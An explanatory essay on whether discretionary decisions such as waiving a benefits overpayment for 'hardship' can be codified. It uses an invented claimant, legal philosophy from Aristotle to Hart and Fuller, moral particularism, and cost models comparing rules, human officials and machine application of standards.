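# Judgement, reason and context in algorithmic decisions: what cannot be fully written into code

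## What a discretionary decision is and what writing it into code would mean

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes by weighing the circumstances of the case. Judges use it when they set bail or pass sentence, social workers when they decide whether a child is safe at home, and benefits officers when they decide whether to pursue a debt. Governments have long used computers for parts of such decisions, but people still dispute whether anyone could codify the judgement involved. Codifying it would mean stating in advance, in explicit conditions, what the decision will be in every case. Those who say this is impossible are often making several distinct claims at once, about what rules can do, what drawbacks they have and who ought to decide.

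### An invented case

In an invented case, a benefits office paid a woman 900 too much because a clerk entered her new working hours late. The office may recover the money, but the regulation also lets it waive repayment "where recovery would cause hardship". Its internal guidance presumes hardship when a person earns below 1,200 a month, with similar limits for household income and for income left after rent. The woman earns 1,230 and is just over the other limits too. She is nursing her father, who is dying at home. She has turned down extra shifts, sleeps badly, pays for taxis to the hospital, and has written the office a two-page letter about all of it.

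Britain has a close counterpart. Claimants there once had to repay an overpayment only if they had misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact, according to Spicker in *Discretion in overpayment recovery*. In 2013 this changed to a general power to recover overpayments, with discretion to waive them. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, the statutory words are "may recover", which give the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) a power but not a duty, as the charity CPAG (2025) points out in a template letter for advisers. In most cases the department can make a claimant repay, whoever was at fault, according to the housing charity Shelter's guide *Recovery of universal credit overpayments*. The department refused three times to waive £8,623.20 that it had overpaid K, a mother of disabled sons, through its own repeated mistakes. In February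 2023 the High Court ruled the refusals unlawful, as Public Law Project, the legal charity that acted for K, reported in *DWP acted unlawfully in seeking to recover £8k of client's debt* (2023).

In the invented example, the official has to find out what the woman earns, how ill her father is and whether anyone else could look after him. The official chooses whether to telephone, whether to ask for a doctor's letter and whether to believe what she has written. Under the Guides to Social Policy Law's *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances*, Australian officials deciding whether to waive a benefit debt should generally take the debtor's own statement as true unless other evidence contradicts it, and may ask for more evidence when the debt is particularly large.

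The decision-maker must then classify the facts, including whether exhaustion or the shifts she turned down count as hardship. In *Discretion and Rules*, the law professor Schneider (1992) describes a "vast borderland" between fact and law where judges have generous discretion, and gives the example of the "reasonable man" in accident law. General words have clear cases, but also cases that their users never settled. Philosophers call this open texture, and this claimant may well be one of the unsettled cases.

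Applying the norm means attaching a legal consequence to the classified facts. If the norm is a rule, its content is settled before the case arises, and applying it takes no effort, as in checking that 1,230 is not below 1,200. "Hardship" is a standard, so its content is settled only when somebody applies it. Even after a finding of hardship, the word "may" means that a waiver is permitted but not required.

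So the official still has to weigh whether to waive the whole 900, waive half, postpone recovery or refuse. The office caused the debt, which counts in the claimant's favour, but other people in similar difficulty have repaid, which counts against her. Her father's illness will end, probably soon. Australian officials face the same considerations. They may waive part of a debt, or write it off for a time if the difficulty is likely to be temporary. As a tribunal held in 2007, they must also consider the general administration of the benefits system as well as the individual's circumstances. Financial hardship alone is never enough for this kind of waiver. Caring responsibilities are a relevant factor, so the invented claimant's care for her father might help her more there than her lack of money.

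Two steps follow the choice. First, the official gives reasons, which in the Australian scheme must include a summary of the evidence considered. Second, someone answers for the result. The claimant can complain to that person, a superior can overrule them, and a court can call them to account, as the High Court did in K's case. In practice all these steps overlap, since an official moved by the letter will look harder for facts that support it. It is still useful to separate them because a machine can take over one step without taking over the others.

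### Discretion in law and at the counter

Lawyers use the word "discretion" for several things. Dworkin (1967), arguing in *The Model of Rules* against the idea that judges are free to make law where the rules don't settle a case, separated a strong sense from two weak ones. In one weak sense, an official has discretion when applying the relevant standard takes judgement and can't be done mechanically. In the other, the official has the last word, and no one else can reverse the decision. In the strong sense, an official has discretion when no standard set by the authority binds them on the point in question. Dworkin gives the example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If he is told to pick his five most experienced men, he must use judgement, but he can get the choice wrong by the order's own standard. If he is told to pick any five, he has strong discretion, though others can still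 criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite.

The benefits case contains both kinds of discretion. To apply "hardship", the official has to judge a question set by the regulation. "May" gives the official something closer to the sergeant's free pick, although public law still requires the choice to be lawful and proportionate. Codifying "hardship" means writing down answers to the legislature's question, whereas whoever codifies "may" is making policy, because the legislature gave that choice to someone else. German administrative law makes the same distinction. An agency there may fully automate a decision only if a statute allows it and the law leaves no room for judgement in either interpreting the conditions or choosing the outcome, as Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) explain in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*.

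*Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (Stephenson, 2006) collects the usual explanations for why legislatures leave room for discretion. Legislators may want experts to settle technical questions, want to avoid blame for unpopular choices, want opportunities to do favours for constituents, be unable to reach a stable agreement, or face the "impossibility (or excessive cost)" of settling every issue in advance. Only the last explanation has much to do with codification. If a parliament wrote "hardship" because its members could not agree on a definition, a workable definition may still exist. The vagueness of a statute is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the judgement it requires cannot be written down.

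Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) offers better evidence. It studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face, and argued that their many small decisions effectively become public policy. Lipsky gave three reasons why their discretion survives attempts to remove it. First, their situations are often too complicated to reduce to "programmatic formats". No police officer, for example, could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, their work requires them to respond to the human side of a case, because the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Third, discretion supports the workers' self-regard and the clients' belief that the worker can help, which makes the welfare state more legitimate. Even if the third reason is correct, it explains why discretion persists without showing that rules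 would produce worse decisions.

Lipsky also denied that more rules mean less discretion. Welfare regulations in the United States were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the basic ones and had to choose among the others. In his example of hospitals for military veterans, the rule was clear, but doctors exercised discretion in deciding which facts to record. Regulations barred them from treating outpatients, except people about to be admitted. The doctors entered patients under the exception and then admitted very few of them. When the hospitals introduced a lawful outpatient category, one hospital put 148 people in it within five months. Of these, 51 came directly from the exception list, which shrank from 122 to 73.

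Software has not ended this. In Ontario, a computer system cut off welfare payments to clients whose records were out of date. One caseworker told Jennifer Raso that she entered "independent job search" as a placeholder for people she had not yet managed to meet, and explained why in the notes box. But officials can also give up discretion that the law has given them. Lorne Sossin and Laurie Pottie found that staff in Canadian welfare offices treated non-binding guidelines as law and seldom opened the statute. Staff in the invented office could come to treat the 1,200 limit the same way, and the claimant would lose because of a number that is not in the regulation.

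Lipsky wrote that the nature of the work makes it "difficult, if not impossible" to cut discretion severely, though he conceded that some public-facing jobs, such as traffic duty, involve little of it. He was describing what people did with the rules of the 1970s. His account is strong evidence that discretion returns when managers try to remove it from human staff's work, but much weaker evidence about a system with no staff.

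### Four ways for a machine to enter

Whether a decision is codified depends on who decides what counts as "hardship" and when, not on whether a computer is used. A clerk who applies only a printed list of forty conditions is carrying out a codified decision, but software that just forwards the claimant's letter to an official hasn't codified anything.

With a hand-written program, people settle the decision beforehand. Policy staff write the conditions and programmers turn them into instructions, such as "if income is below 1,200, waive; otherwise, recover". The program treats like entries alike every time, which no office of people does. But as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the institution must fix all its criteria in advance. This leaves no room for a detail that nobody anticipated, so if the form has no box for a dying father,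 the program outputs "recover".

A predictive model is a formula fitted to past cases that gives a score or forecast for a new one. Barocas and colleagues distinguish two uses of such formulas, and the invented office could try either. It could fit the formula to several thousand old waiver decisions, so that the score estimates how likely its officials would have been to waive. The office wouldn't have to define hardship to do this, but the score would reproduce its officials' habits, including any meanness. Or it could forecast some measurable event, such as rent arrears within six months of recovery. That would quietly replace hardship with arrears, and this claimant may pay her rent on time but go without other things.

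A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that reads a case described in prose and answers in prose. The office could give it the regulation, the guidance and the two-page letter, and ask whether recovery would cause hardship. No one would need to have decided beforehand that a dying father counts. This would be a machine decision without codification in the sense used here, so the argument that machines cannot exercise discretion because they only follow explicit rules does not directly apply to it. Testing would have to show whether the model's answers are sound and whether it would give the same answer if the letter were worse written. The model will also give reasons on request, but even fluent reasons may not be the ones that produced the result.

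In a hybrid decision, a machine recommends or sorts and a person decides. An override is a decision by the official that departs from the recommendation. Mitrou and colleagues want more human control where relevant information is unstructured or not known in advance, where it is unclear which law applies, or where values and interests compete. The invented case meets at least two of these conditions, since the letter is unstructured prose and mercy to one debtor is in tension with fairness to the others. But the term "hybrid" covers very different arrangements. If a program approves everyone below 1,200 and passes the remaining files to an official, a person reads this claimant's file. If the program also closes every file above 1,200 except those flagged for fraud, nobody reads hers, though the office can still say that people make decisions in its system.

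### Three claims

The impossibility claim is that no set of explicit rules gives the right decision in every case. Suppose this is true of hardship. The drafters add "caring for a dying parent" to their list, and the next letter comes from a man caring for the dying neighbour who brought him up. However long the list grows, it will leave somebody out. The office might still be right to use it if it gives the wrong decision in one case in five hundred and costs little to maintain, while officials deciding without it get fifty in five hundred wrong. People also need not object to a machine deciding, since a language model might recognise the man's case as hardship. In this example, the impossibility claim is true and the other two claims are false.

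The claim of cost is that such rules could be written but would cost more, in drafting and in errors, than they save. Suppose an office receives 300 waiver requests a year, and each takes an official one hour at 40 an hour. Deciding them by hand costs 12,000 a year, and correcting mistakes costs perhaps another 5,000. Suppose also that a complete and correct list of conditions exists, but keeping it up to date with changes in benefits law costs 20,000 a year, not counting the drafting. The list would lose money every year, even though it is possible to write and no one is wronged if a computer runs it. The difference between cost and impossibility matters because prices change, though Stephenson's phrase "impossibility (or excessive cost)" puts the two claims side by side as if it mattered little. If drafting and upkeep fell to 10,000 a year, the objection from running costs would disappear,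 but a true claim of impossibility would still hold.

The claim of answerability is that a person should decide even where a machine would decide as well. Someone who makes this claim can grant that the list is complete, cheap and never wrong. On this view, the office owes the claimant a person who has read her letter, who can tell her why she must pay or need not, and whom she can hold to that answer afterwards. Defenders of the claim need a moral argument about what the state owes people over whom it has power, not a report of public feeling. Lipsky offered something closer to a description of how people felt when he wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". He may have been right about the society he knew, but a later one could feel differently without having answered the moral question.

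## Why no set of rules covers every case

The claim that no set of rules can cover every case is far older than computers, and its defenders have reached it from very different premises. Some argue that the world is too varied for any legislature to list every case. Others argue that applying a rule requires judgement, however good the list. Drafters can add a missing case once someone points it out, but adding more text doesn't remove the need for judgement in applying it.

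### Aristotle on correcting the law

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that equity is a kind of justice that corrects legal justice. He is resolving a puzzle that arises because people praise both what is just and the equitable person, who doesn't insist on the letter of the law. If equity and justice differ, one of them would seem not to be good, and if both are good, they would seem to be the same thing.

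Aristotle argues that law needs correcting because all law is general, and on some matters no general statement is correct. A legislator who has to make a law on such a matter chooses what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. So even a well-drafted law gives the wrong result in some cases, and someone has to correct it by deciding as the legislator would have decided if present. Aristotle compares this kind of correction to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

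Aristotle's case depends almost entirely on the premise that it is impossible to make a correct general statement about some matters, and he gives little argument for it. He locates the error "in the nature of the thing", but his remedy also fits a weaker view. The judge supplies what the legislator "would have put into his law if he had known", which implies that each omission could be written into the law once someone notices it. To show that no set of rules can cover every case, Aristotle also needs the premise that such additions would never end. That is plausible, but it depends on how varied human affairs are, and it may be truer of rules about hardship than of rules about parking.

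Aristotle's cases can be clear ones. The claimant in the invented benefits case is plainly over the income limit, so nobody doubts what the office's guidance implies. If the result is wrong, that is because the limit is under-inclusive, meaning that it misses a case within its purpose.

### Why rules do not apply themselves

Kant's argument applies to every rule, including those that give good results. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he defined judgement as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). A second rule could specify how to decide whether a case falls under the first, but applying the second rule also takes judgement, and so would applying a third. At some point, people must therefore apply a rule without a further rule for how to apply it. Kant concluded that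 judgement is a talent that people can practise but not teach, and he remarked that a doctor, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules and still stumble in using them.

The benefits office would meet this regress as soon as it tried to explain "hardship". Its guidance might say that hardship includes the serious illness of a close relative. Staff would then ask which illnesses are serious, and if a note defined "serious" as "likely to shorten life", they would ask how likely and by how much. But the regress doesn't show that anyone will get a case wrong. Even the clerk who checks an income against the limit uses judgement in Kant's sense, and does so without difficulty. Kant concludes that every rulebook, even a perfect one, depends on a capacity that is not in it.

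Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) illustrates the gap between a rule and its next application with a teacher who trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers don't rule this out, because his formula and the teacher's agree on the first 500 numbers. The teacher's formula makes the nth number 2n throughout, while the pupil's makes it 2n up to the 500th number and 4n − 1,000 after that. The teacher can add an explanation, such as "do the same thing at every step", but the pupil can interpret those words in his own way too.

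A rule's wording and past applications always fit more than one way of continuing, and any further explanation can also be taken in more than one way. The words and examples alone therefore do not determine the next step. Wittgenstein put this as a paradox, that a rule could determine no course of action because every course of action "can be made out to accord with the rule". He thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding, though some readers write as if he accepted it. People can grasp a rule without interpreting it, he argued, and they show this in what they call obeying it and going against it. Pupils continue in the same way because teachers train them in a shared practice. On this view, rules do settle cases, but only among people who already respond to them in much the same way.

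### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs some standard cases that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate with it. Around these lies a "penumbra" of things that share some features with the standard cases and lack others. A judge can deduce what follows if roller skates are vehicles, but not whether they are. In such cases the judge has to choose, and a sound choice depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

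Three years later, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. He took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that language is necessarily open-textured. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against stretching Hart's legal point to cover Waismann's more technical one. Hart also argued that uncertainty would remain even with a second set of rules for interpreting the first, an idea that sounds promising to programmers. Such canons of interpretation reduce uncertainty, but they too contain general words that someone must interpret, which leads to the same regress Kant described.

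The chapter adds an argument that does not depend on language. Legislators don't know every combination of facts that will arise, so they have not fully decided what they want. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, which nobody had thought of. When one turns up, they have to decide what they want as well as what "vehicle" means. Hart conceded that if the world had a finite number of features, and legislators knew all of them and every way they could combine, they could provide for everything in advance. His claim that this is impossible therefore rests on the limits of human foresight.

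In Hart's account, legislators can freeze the meaning of "vehicle" by listing necessary and sufficient features. The rule will then give an answer for every object, but they can't guarantee that every answer will be correct. The invented office could write an equally complete rule with a bare income test. Hart argued that legislators who fix a rule's meaning in advance settle "in the dark" questions that people can reasonably settle only when they arise, and will be forced to include cases that they would have wanted to leave out.

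Rules work better for some subjects than for others. Hart thought a rule against killing works well because killing nearly always outweighs other considerations, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to describe. Reasonable care in driving is harder to set out in rules because the right precautions depend on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening usually takes little effort, but the delay could be serious if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Hardship seems closer to reasonable care, since income, illness, family and timing all bear on it and none of them regularly settles the matter.

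Lon Fuller of Harvard thought Hart relied too much on the settled core of a word's meaning. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller asks whether a rule against vehicles in a park would forbid local patriots from mounting a working Second World War truck there on a pedestal as a memorial. His other example is a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but a judge who fined the other man instead would arguably be more faithful to the law.

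Fuller argued that whether a rule covers a case depends on the rule's purpose, which the meaning of a single word like "vehicle" or "sleep" doesn't supply. People overlook this with an ordinary car because a noisy car defeats every purpose the park rule might have, whether to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking in it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sums up Fuller's view as the claim that the language of a rule never determines a legal outcome by itself.

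Whether Hart or Fuller is right matters to anyone writing a program. If Hart is right, software can handle the core and pass the penumbra to a person. If Fuller is right, a program that matches words to facts can go wrong anywhere without warning, since the truck meets every condition for being a vehicle. Perhaps the truck is better described in Aristotle's terms: the rule does cover it, but the result is silly and someone should correct it. That preserves Hart's core as an account of what rules mean, but the programmer still needs someone to notice the truck. Neither Hart nor Fuller tried to estimate how common such cases are. Thought experiments can't settle that question, but experiments in coding statutes offer some evidence.

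### Does morality have a code?

Officials need something close to moral judgement to apply the words "hardship" and "may", so it matters whether morality itself could be written down. McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that it could not, using kindness as an example. A kind person is sensitive to other people's feelings, but fairness sometimes requires an act that hurts them, and a person who missed this would not be acting well. So kindness includes the ability to see when fairness matters more. Since any mixture of such considerations can arise, no one can rank them in advance for every situation. However subtle the rules, the person who wrote them will eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, and not because that person has changed their mind.

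McDowell also denied that good judgement means adding up reasons. When courage requires someone to stay, the danger gives the courageous person no reason at all to leave, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A points system could imitate this by setting one factor to zero, but its drafters would still face the original difficulty of saying in advance when to do so.

McDowell expected resistance from readers who assume that consistent behaviour must come from some principle, stated or not. He answered them with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to keep adding 2. If even adding 2 rests on shared human responses, then resting on them is no defect in moral judgement, and people can be consistent without a formula. This argument is persuasive, but it only removes a reason to think that a moral code must exist, without showing that none does. McDowell's case for the stronger conclusion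 rests largely on his remark that codification should seem "quite implausible" to an unprejudiced eye.

W. D. Ross held that certain considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in favour of an act, though no exceptionless principle gives the overall verdict. Jonathan Dancy later went further, in a position called moral particularism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains, he doubts even that such considerations always count in favour. His main premise is holism about reasons, the idea that a fact that counts one way in one case may count the other way, or not at all, in the next. The invented claimant turned down extra shifts. Usually that would count against her plea of hardship, but she did it to nurse her father, so it counts in her favour. If the way any fact counts can change like this, a principle that always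 counts it the same way will sometimes mislead. In the strongest defensible version of particularism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the rationality of moral judgement in no way depends on a supply of principles, which are at best "crutches".

Defenders of principles accept the example but reject the conclusion. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a fact counts. "Turning down work counts against a waiver, unless the claimant did it to care for someone" is still a principle. Brad Hooker similarly argues that Dancy's distinctions between reasons and the conditions that enable, disable or intensify them do not entail particularism. Hooker also objects that people find it hard to trust someone whose conduct no principle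 makes predictable. This matters especially for a public office, whose clients need to know roughly what to expect. A review of Dancy's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that even if people can think morally without principles, they may not do it well.

The particularist can answer that the "unless" clauses never run out. *Principlism, uncodifiability, and the problem of specification* defends this as the thesis that no one can finitely or reasonably detail the exceptions to moral principles. McKeever and Ridge argue instead that a person with a finite mind who reliably judges new cases correctly must be responding to a manageable range of considerations, so someone could in principle articulate them. The dispute remains open. But even if McKeever and Ridge are right, the benefits office still could not leave the whole decision to a program. The principle about turning down work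 contains the phrase "care for someone", and an official still has to decide whether a weekly visit to an aunt counts. Hooker himself allows that people need imagination and interpretation to apply moral rules.

### From uncodifiable to uncomputable

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these arguments against machines in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons that select their own targets. The legal philosopher John Danaher set out their reasoning in premises in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

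1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors meant this as a limit in principle that would hold for every future machine. They argued mostly for the second premise, citing McDowell and Dancy. They supported the claim that any computer would need a code by drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce people's tacit and intuitive knowledge.

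The first premise is the weak one. Danaher objected that programmers don't give a machine-learning system a set of moral principles. They write a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of sample cases, and the resulting pattern may be one that nobody has stated or could state. Hardly anyone can list the conditions that identify a familiar face, for example, yet phones recognise their owners. So the fact that nobody can state a rule doesn't mean that no machine can compute the answer.

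A trained model is a program, and its stored numbers together fix how it will respond to any letter. A defender of the premise might therefore call it a code, but this is a different sense of the word from the one that concerned McDowell, Hart and Aristotle. They were writing about rules that people put into words and then apply. Their arguments give no reason to think that a formula with billions of numbers could not match a good judge's decisions. The argument fails whichever meaning of "codifiable" it uses throughout. If the word means that people can state the conditions, the first premise is false. If it means only that some formula produces the right outputs, the first premise is true, but the philosophers' arguments no longer support the second.

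The regress does not support the argument of Purves and his co-authors either, because it applies equally to people. If needing a rule for every rule made judgement impossible, no human being would ever have applied a rule. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, treat human beings and present AI systems as computational and apply Wittgenstein's remarks to both. Human training ends the regress, and nothing in Kant's or Wittgenstein's reasoning shows that only human training could. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might give scientists good grounds for predicting how a person will continue a series, but he rejects the idea of a mental mechanism that guarantees correctness.

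His account of moral education sounds rather like machine learning. The teacher shows the pupil a few examples, with some discussion of why each was the right thing to do, and the pupil then goes on to new cases. Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could in principle make wise decisions as Aristotle understood them, setting aside the limits of current technology. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on the virtues.

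But McDowell explains the pupil's success by "common human nature and shared forms of life", and a machine has at most a part of that background, through what people have written. A language model might agree with an office's best officials on 500 old waiver requests, then treat the man with the dying neighbour as a stranger to the patient when his letter comes 501st. As with the first 500 numbers, past agreement doesn't guarantee the next answer. This is true of human officials too, but their colleagues have a lifetime's experience of how people handle new cases. Without such experience of a model, they need tests on unfamiliar kinds of case. How language models handle equity is therefore an empirical question.

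Purves and his co-authors also argued that a combatant should act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do even when it hits the right target. They treated this as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh. They conceded that such a weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier in finding out the facts and in carrying out a decision. Danaher illustrates the concession with a soldier of sound moral judgement who selects a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Since the machine may get more cases right on this view, the argument is no longer a claim of impossibility and is closer to the claim of answerability.

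The older arguments still apply to hand-written programs. An office that codifies hardship should expect to get some cases wrong in ways its drafters could not have foreseen, and it needs someone with the power to depart from the list. A trained model may avoid some of those errors, but it is harder to check. Anyone can read a rule such as "below 1,200" and object to it before it affects a claimant, and a court can rule it unlawful. If nobody can state the pattern a model follows, checkers have to test it on cases and compare its answers with their own, so they need the same judgement that the model was supposed to supply. When they disagree with it about a new letter, they have no agreed text to consult. The model may have made a mistake, or the checkers may have missed something. Asking the model won't settle which, because it could be wrong and still answer that it was going on in the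 same way, as Wittgenstein's pupil did.

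## Rules and standards: what to settle in advance and what to leave open

Even a legislature that accepts what Aristotle and Hart said about the limits of general rules has to write something down. For overpaid benefits, it could write "income below 1,200 a month" and accept some bad results, or write "hardship" and leave officials to work out what that requires. American legal scholars have debated this choice since the 1970s, largely as a question of timing, asking whether lawmakers should settle a norm's content before cases arise or officials and judges should settle it as they decide them. Most of the arguments concern cost, trust and power, and they would matter even if a perfect list of conditions were possible.

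### What a rule gains and what it loses

Two US Supreme Court decisions about railway crossings illustrate the choice between rules and standards. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes held that a driver who can't otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. He wanted courts to settle such requirements once and for all, rather than have juries decide in each case what was careful enough. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), railway wagons on the nearest track had blocked a truck driver's view of the line. Justice Cardozo refused to apply Holmes's rule, because a train could appear while the driver was walking back to his truck, so getting out could be useless or even dangerous. He left a jury to decide whether the driver had taken reasonable care. Holmes's rule was over-inclusive, meaning that it applied to cases where it didn't serve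 its purpose.

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as a trade-off. When rules are precise, people know what the law requires, so more of them comply, and those in a dispute can often settle it because both sides can predict what a court would do. But legislators have to gather information and agree before they can enact a precise rule, and agreement is harder to reach when more people have to agree. Precise rules also go out of date. If rents and prices rise, the 1,200 limit protects fewer people until somebody amends it, whereas "hardship" needs no amendment.

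Other scholars doubted that the choice was technical. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, argued that disputes about the form of law and about its substance are "aspects of a single conflict". A rule directs an official to respond in a fixed way to facts that are easy to recognise, such as a person's age. A standard refers directly to an aim of the law, such as fairness or good faith. Kennedy associated rules with individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests and must live with the results, and standards with altruism, the view that people owe it to one another to share and make some sacrifices. On this account, an official who insists on the income limit also takes a position on what the public owes a woman nursing her father.

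The link is looser than Duncan Kennedy's pairing suggests. A rule that waives every debt owed by people below 1,200 protects poor claimants from a mean official more reliably than an appeal to the official's sense of fairness does. Kathleen Sullivan found in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) that the conservative members of the US Supreme Court had split over form. Justice Scalia wanted rules, while Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter preferred standards, and the difference affected results in important cases, including those on abortion.

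Pierre Schlag had already suggested, in *Rules and Standards* (1985), that neither side wins because the arguments come in matched pairs. Certainty lets honest people plan, but it also lets dishonest people go to the limit of what is allowed, and the flexibility that allows mercy also allows favouritism. Schlag also separated the trigger of a legal norm from its response. A ten-dollar fine for sounds above 70 decibels has a hard trigger and a hard response, while a power to prohibit "excessive loudness" on proof of serious harm is soft in both. The waiver regulation is also soft in both, since "hardship" is the trigger and "may" governs the response. The office could harden only the trigger, by saying that officials *may* waive a debt when income is below 1,200, or only the response, by saying that they *must* waive the whole debt when recovery would cause hardship. People who propose to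 codify a decision often don't say which of these they mean.

### Following a rule that gives the wrong answer

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) examines why anyone should obey a rule rather than act on its purpose. A restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to spare customers annoyance, is over-inclusive because it excludes placid dogs and under-inclusive because it admits screaming children. When a rule agrees with its purpose, it seems unnecessary, and when the two conflict, following the rule seems to be a mistake. Schauer accepted that following rules can never give better results than perfect judgement would, but replied that the people who apply rules don't have perfect judgement.

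Suppose the income limit gives the wrong result in 30 of every 1,000 cases. If officials may depart from it whenever they think it wrong, they correct 20 of these, but sympathy, prejudice or poor information also leads them to depart from it in 40 cases where it was right. Errors rise from 30 to 50. Telling officials to depart only when the limit is clearly wrong may not help much, because they were probably as sure in the 40 cases as in the 20. Better officials would correct more errors than they introduced, so Schauer's argument supports a rule only where following it produces fewer errors than free judgement would.

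Schauer put even more weight on rules as a way of dividing power. An official who follows a rule accepts that deciding the matter was somebody else's job, even if that person decided it badly. Schauer acknowledged that the legislature may have good reason to want every official to obey the limit, while the official who knows that this claimant's father is dying has good reason not to. He didn't think argument could remove this conflict, though he thought a legal system could treat its rules as presumptively binding and let officials set one aside for especially strong reasons. He was also sceptical of the common defence that rules are fairer because they treat like cases alike, since they do so partly by ignoring differences that matter.

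Cass Sunstein warned in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that strict rules can lead people to use discretion out of sight, as when police officers don't arrest or juries don't convict and nobody records why. The hospital doctors in Lipsky's study did much the same. Sunstein pointed to forms between a strict rule and an open standard, such as presumptions, lists of factors and reasoning from decided cases. The invented office's guidance is a presumption, so most files take a minute, but an official still reads the file of the woman on 1,230. This works only if officials don't treat the limit as binding, which is how the Canadian welfare staff treated their guidelines.

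### Counting the costs

In the most influential economic account, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law should require. Lawmakers do this once for a rule, before anyone acts, while officials and judges do it afterwards for a standard and may have to repeat it in every case. Rules therefore cost more to make and standards cost more to apply, so a rule tends to be better for situations that come up often and resemble one another. A standard suits rare or varied situations, because lawmakers who write detailed rules for them may work out answers that nobody ever needs.

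Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex that content is. A rule can contain one income limit or forty conditions, and an official can apply a standard such as "hardship" crudely by looking only at a payslip. Critics who call rules over-inclusive and under-inclusive are often comparing a simple rule with a standard they imagine being applied carefully. A fair comparison would match a simple rule with an equally simple use of the standard, or a detailed rule with a careful use of it.

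A simplified version of Kaplow's model fits in one line:

total cost = D + N(a + e)

D is the cost of drafting the norm, N the number of cases, a the cost of applying the norm to one case, and e the expected cost of error per case, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a large benefits agency is choosing between a detailed hardship rule and a standard that says only "hardship". The rule costs 200,000 to draft, 10 per case to apply and 30 per case in errors. The standard costs 20,000 to draft because lawmakers leave most questions open, but 60 per case to apply because officials need longer for each file. Officials also make fewer serious mistakes under the standard, so errors cost 15 per case.

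For N cases, the rule costs 200,000 + 40N in total and the standard costs 20,000 + 75N. The rule costs 180,000 more to draft but 35 less per case to apply, so it becomes cheaper above about 5,143 cases. An agency with 300 requests a year would need seventeen years to reach that number, and by then the benefits system would have changed several times.

Suppose a machine applies the standard for 5 a case instead of 60. If its mistakes cost no more than the officials' did, the standard is cheaper than the rule at any number of cases, because it costs less both to draft and to use. If the error cost rises from 15 to 45 a case, the standard's total becomes 20,000 + 50N, and the rule is cheaper above 18,000 cases.

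| Arrangement | Total cost | 2,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 200,000 + 40N | 280,000 | 600,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Standard, applied by officials | 20,000 + 75N | 170,000 | 770,000 | 2,270,000 |
| Standard, applied by a machine, e = 15 | 20,000 + 20N | 60,000 | 220,000 | 620,000 |
| Standard, applied by a machine, e = 45 | 20,000 + 50N | 120,000 | 520,000 | 1,520,000 |

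Once application is this cheap, the comparison depends mostly on error. In this example, the machine's error cost could be as high as 35, more than double that of the officials, and the standard would still cost less than the rule at every volume. An agency may not notice the higher error cost, because it pays for drafting and staff time from its own budget, while claimants bear much of e, in unpaid rent or in a father left alone while his daughter takes extra shifts. A manager who looks only at the agency's accounts will see a saving of 55 a case and no cost.

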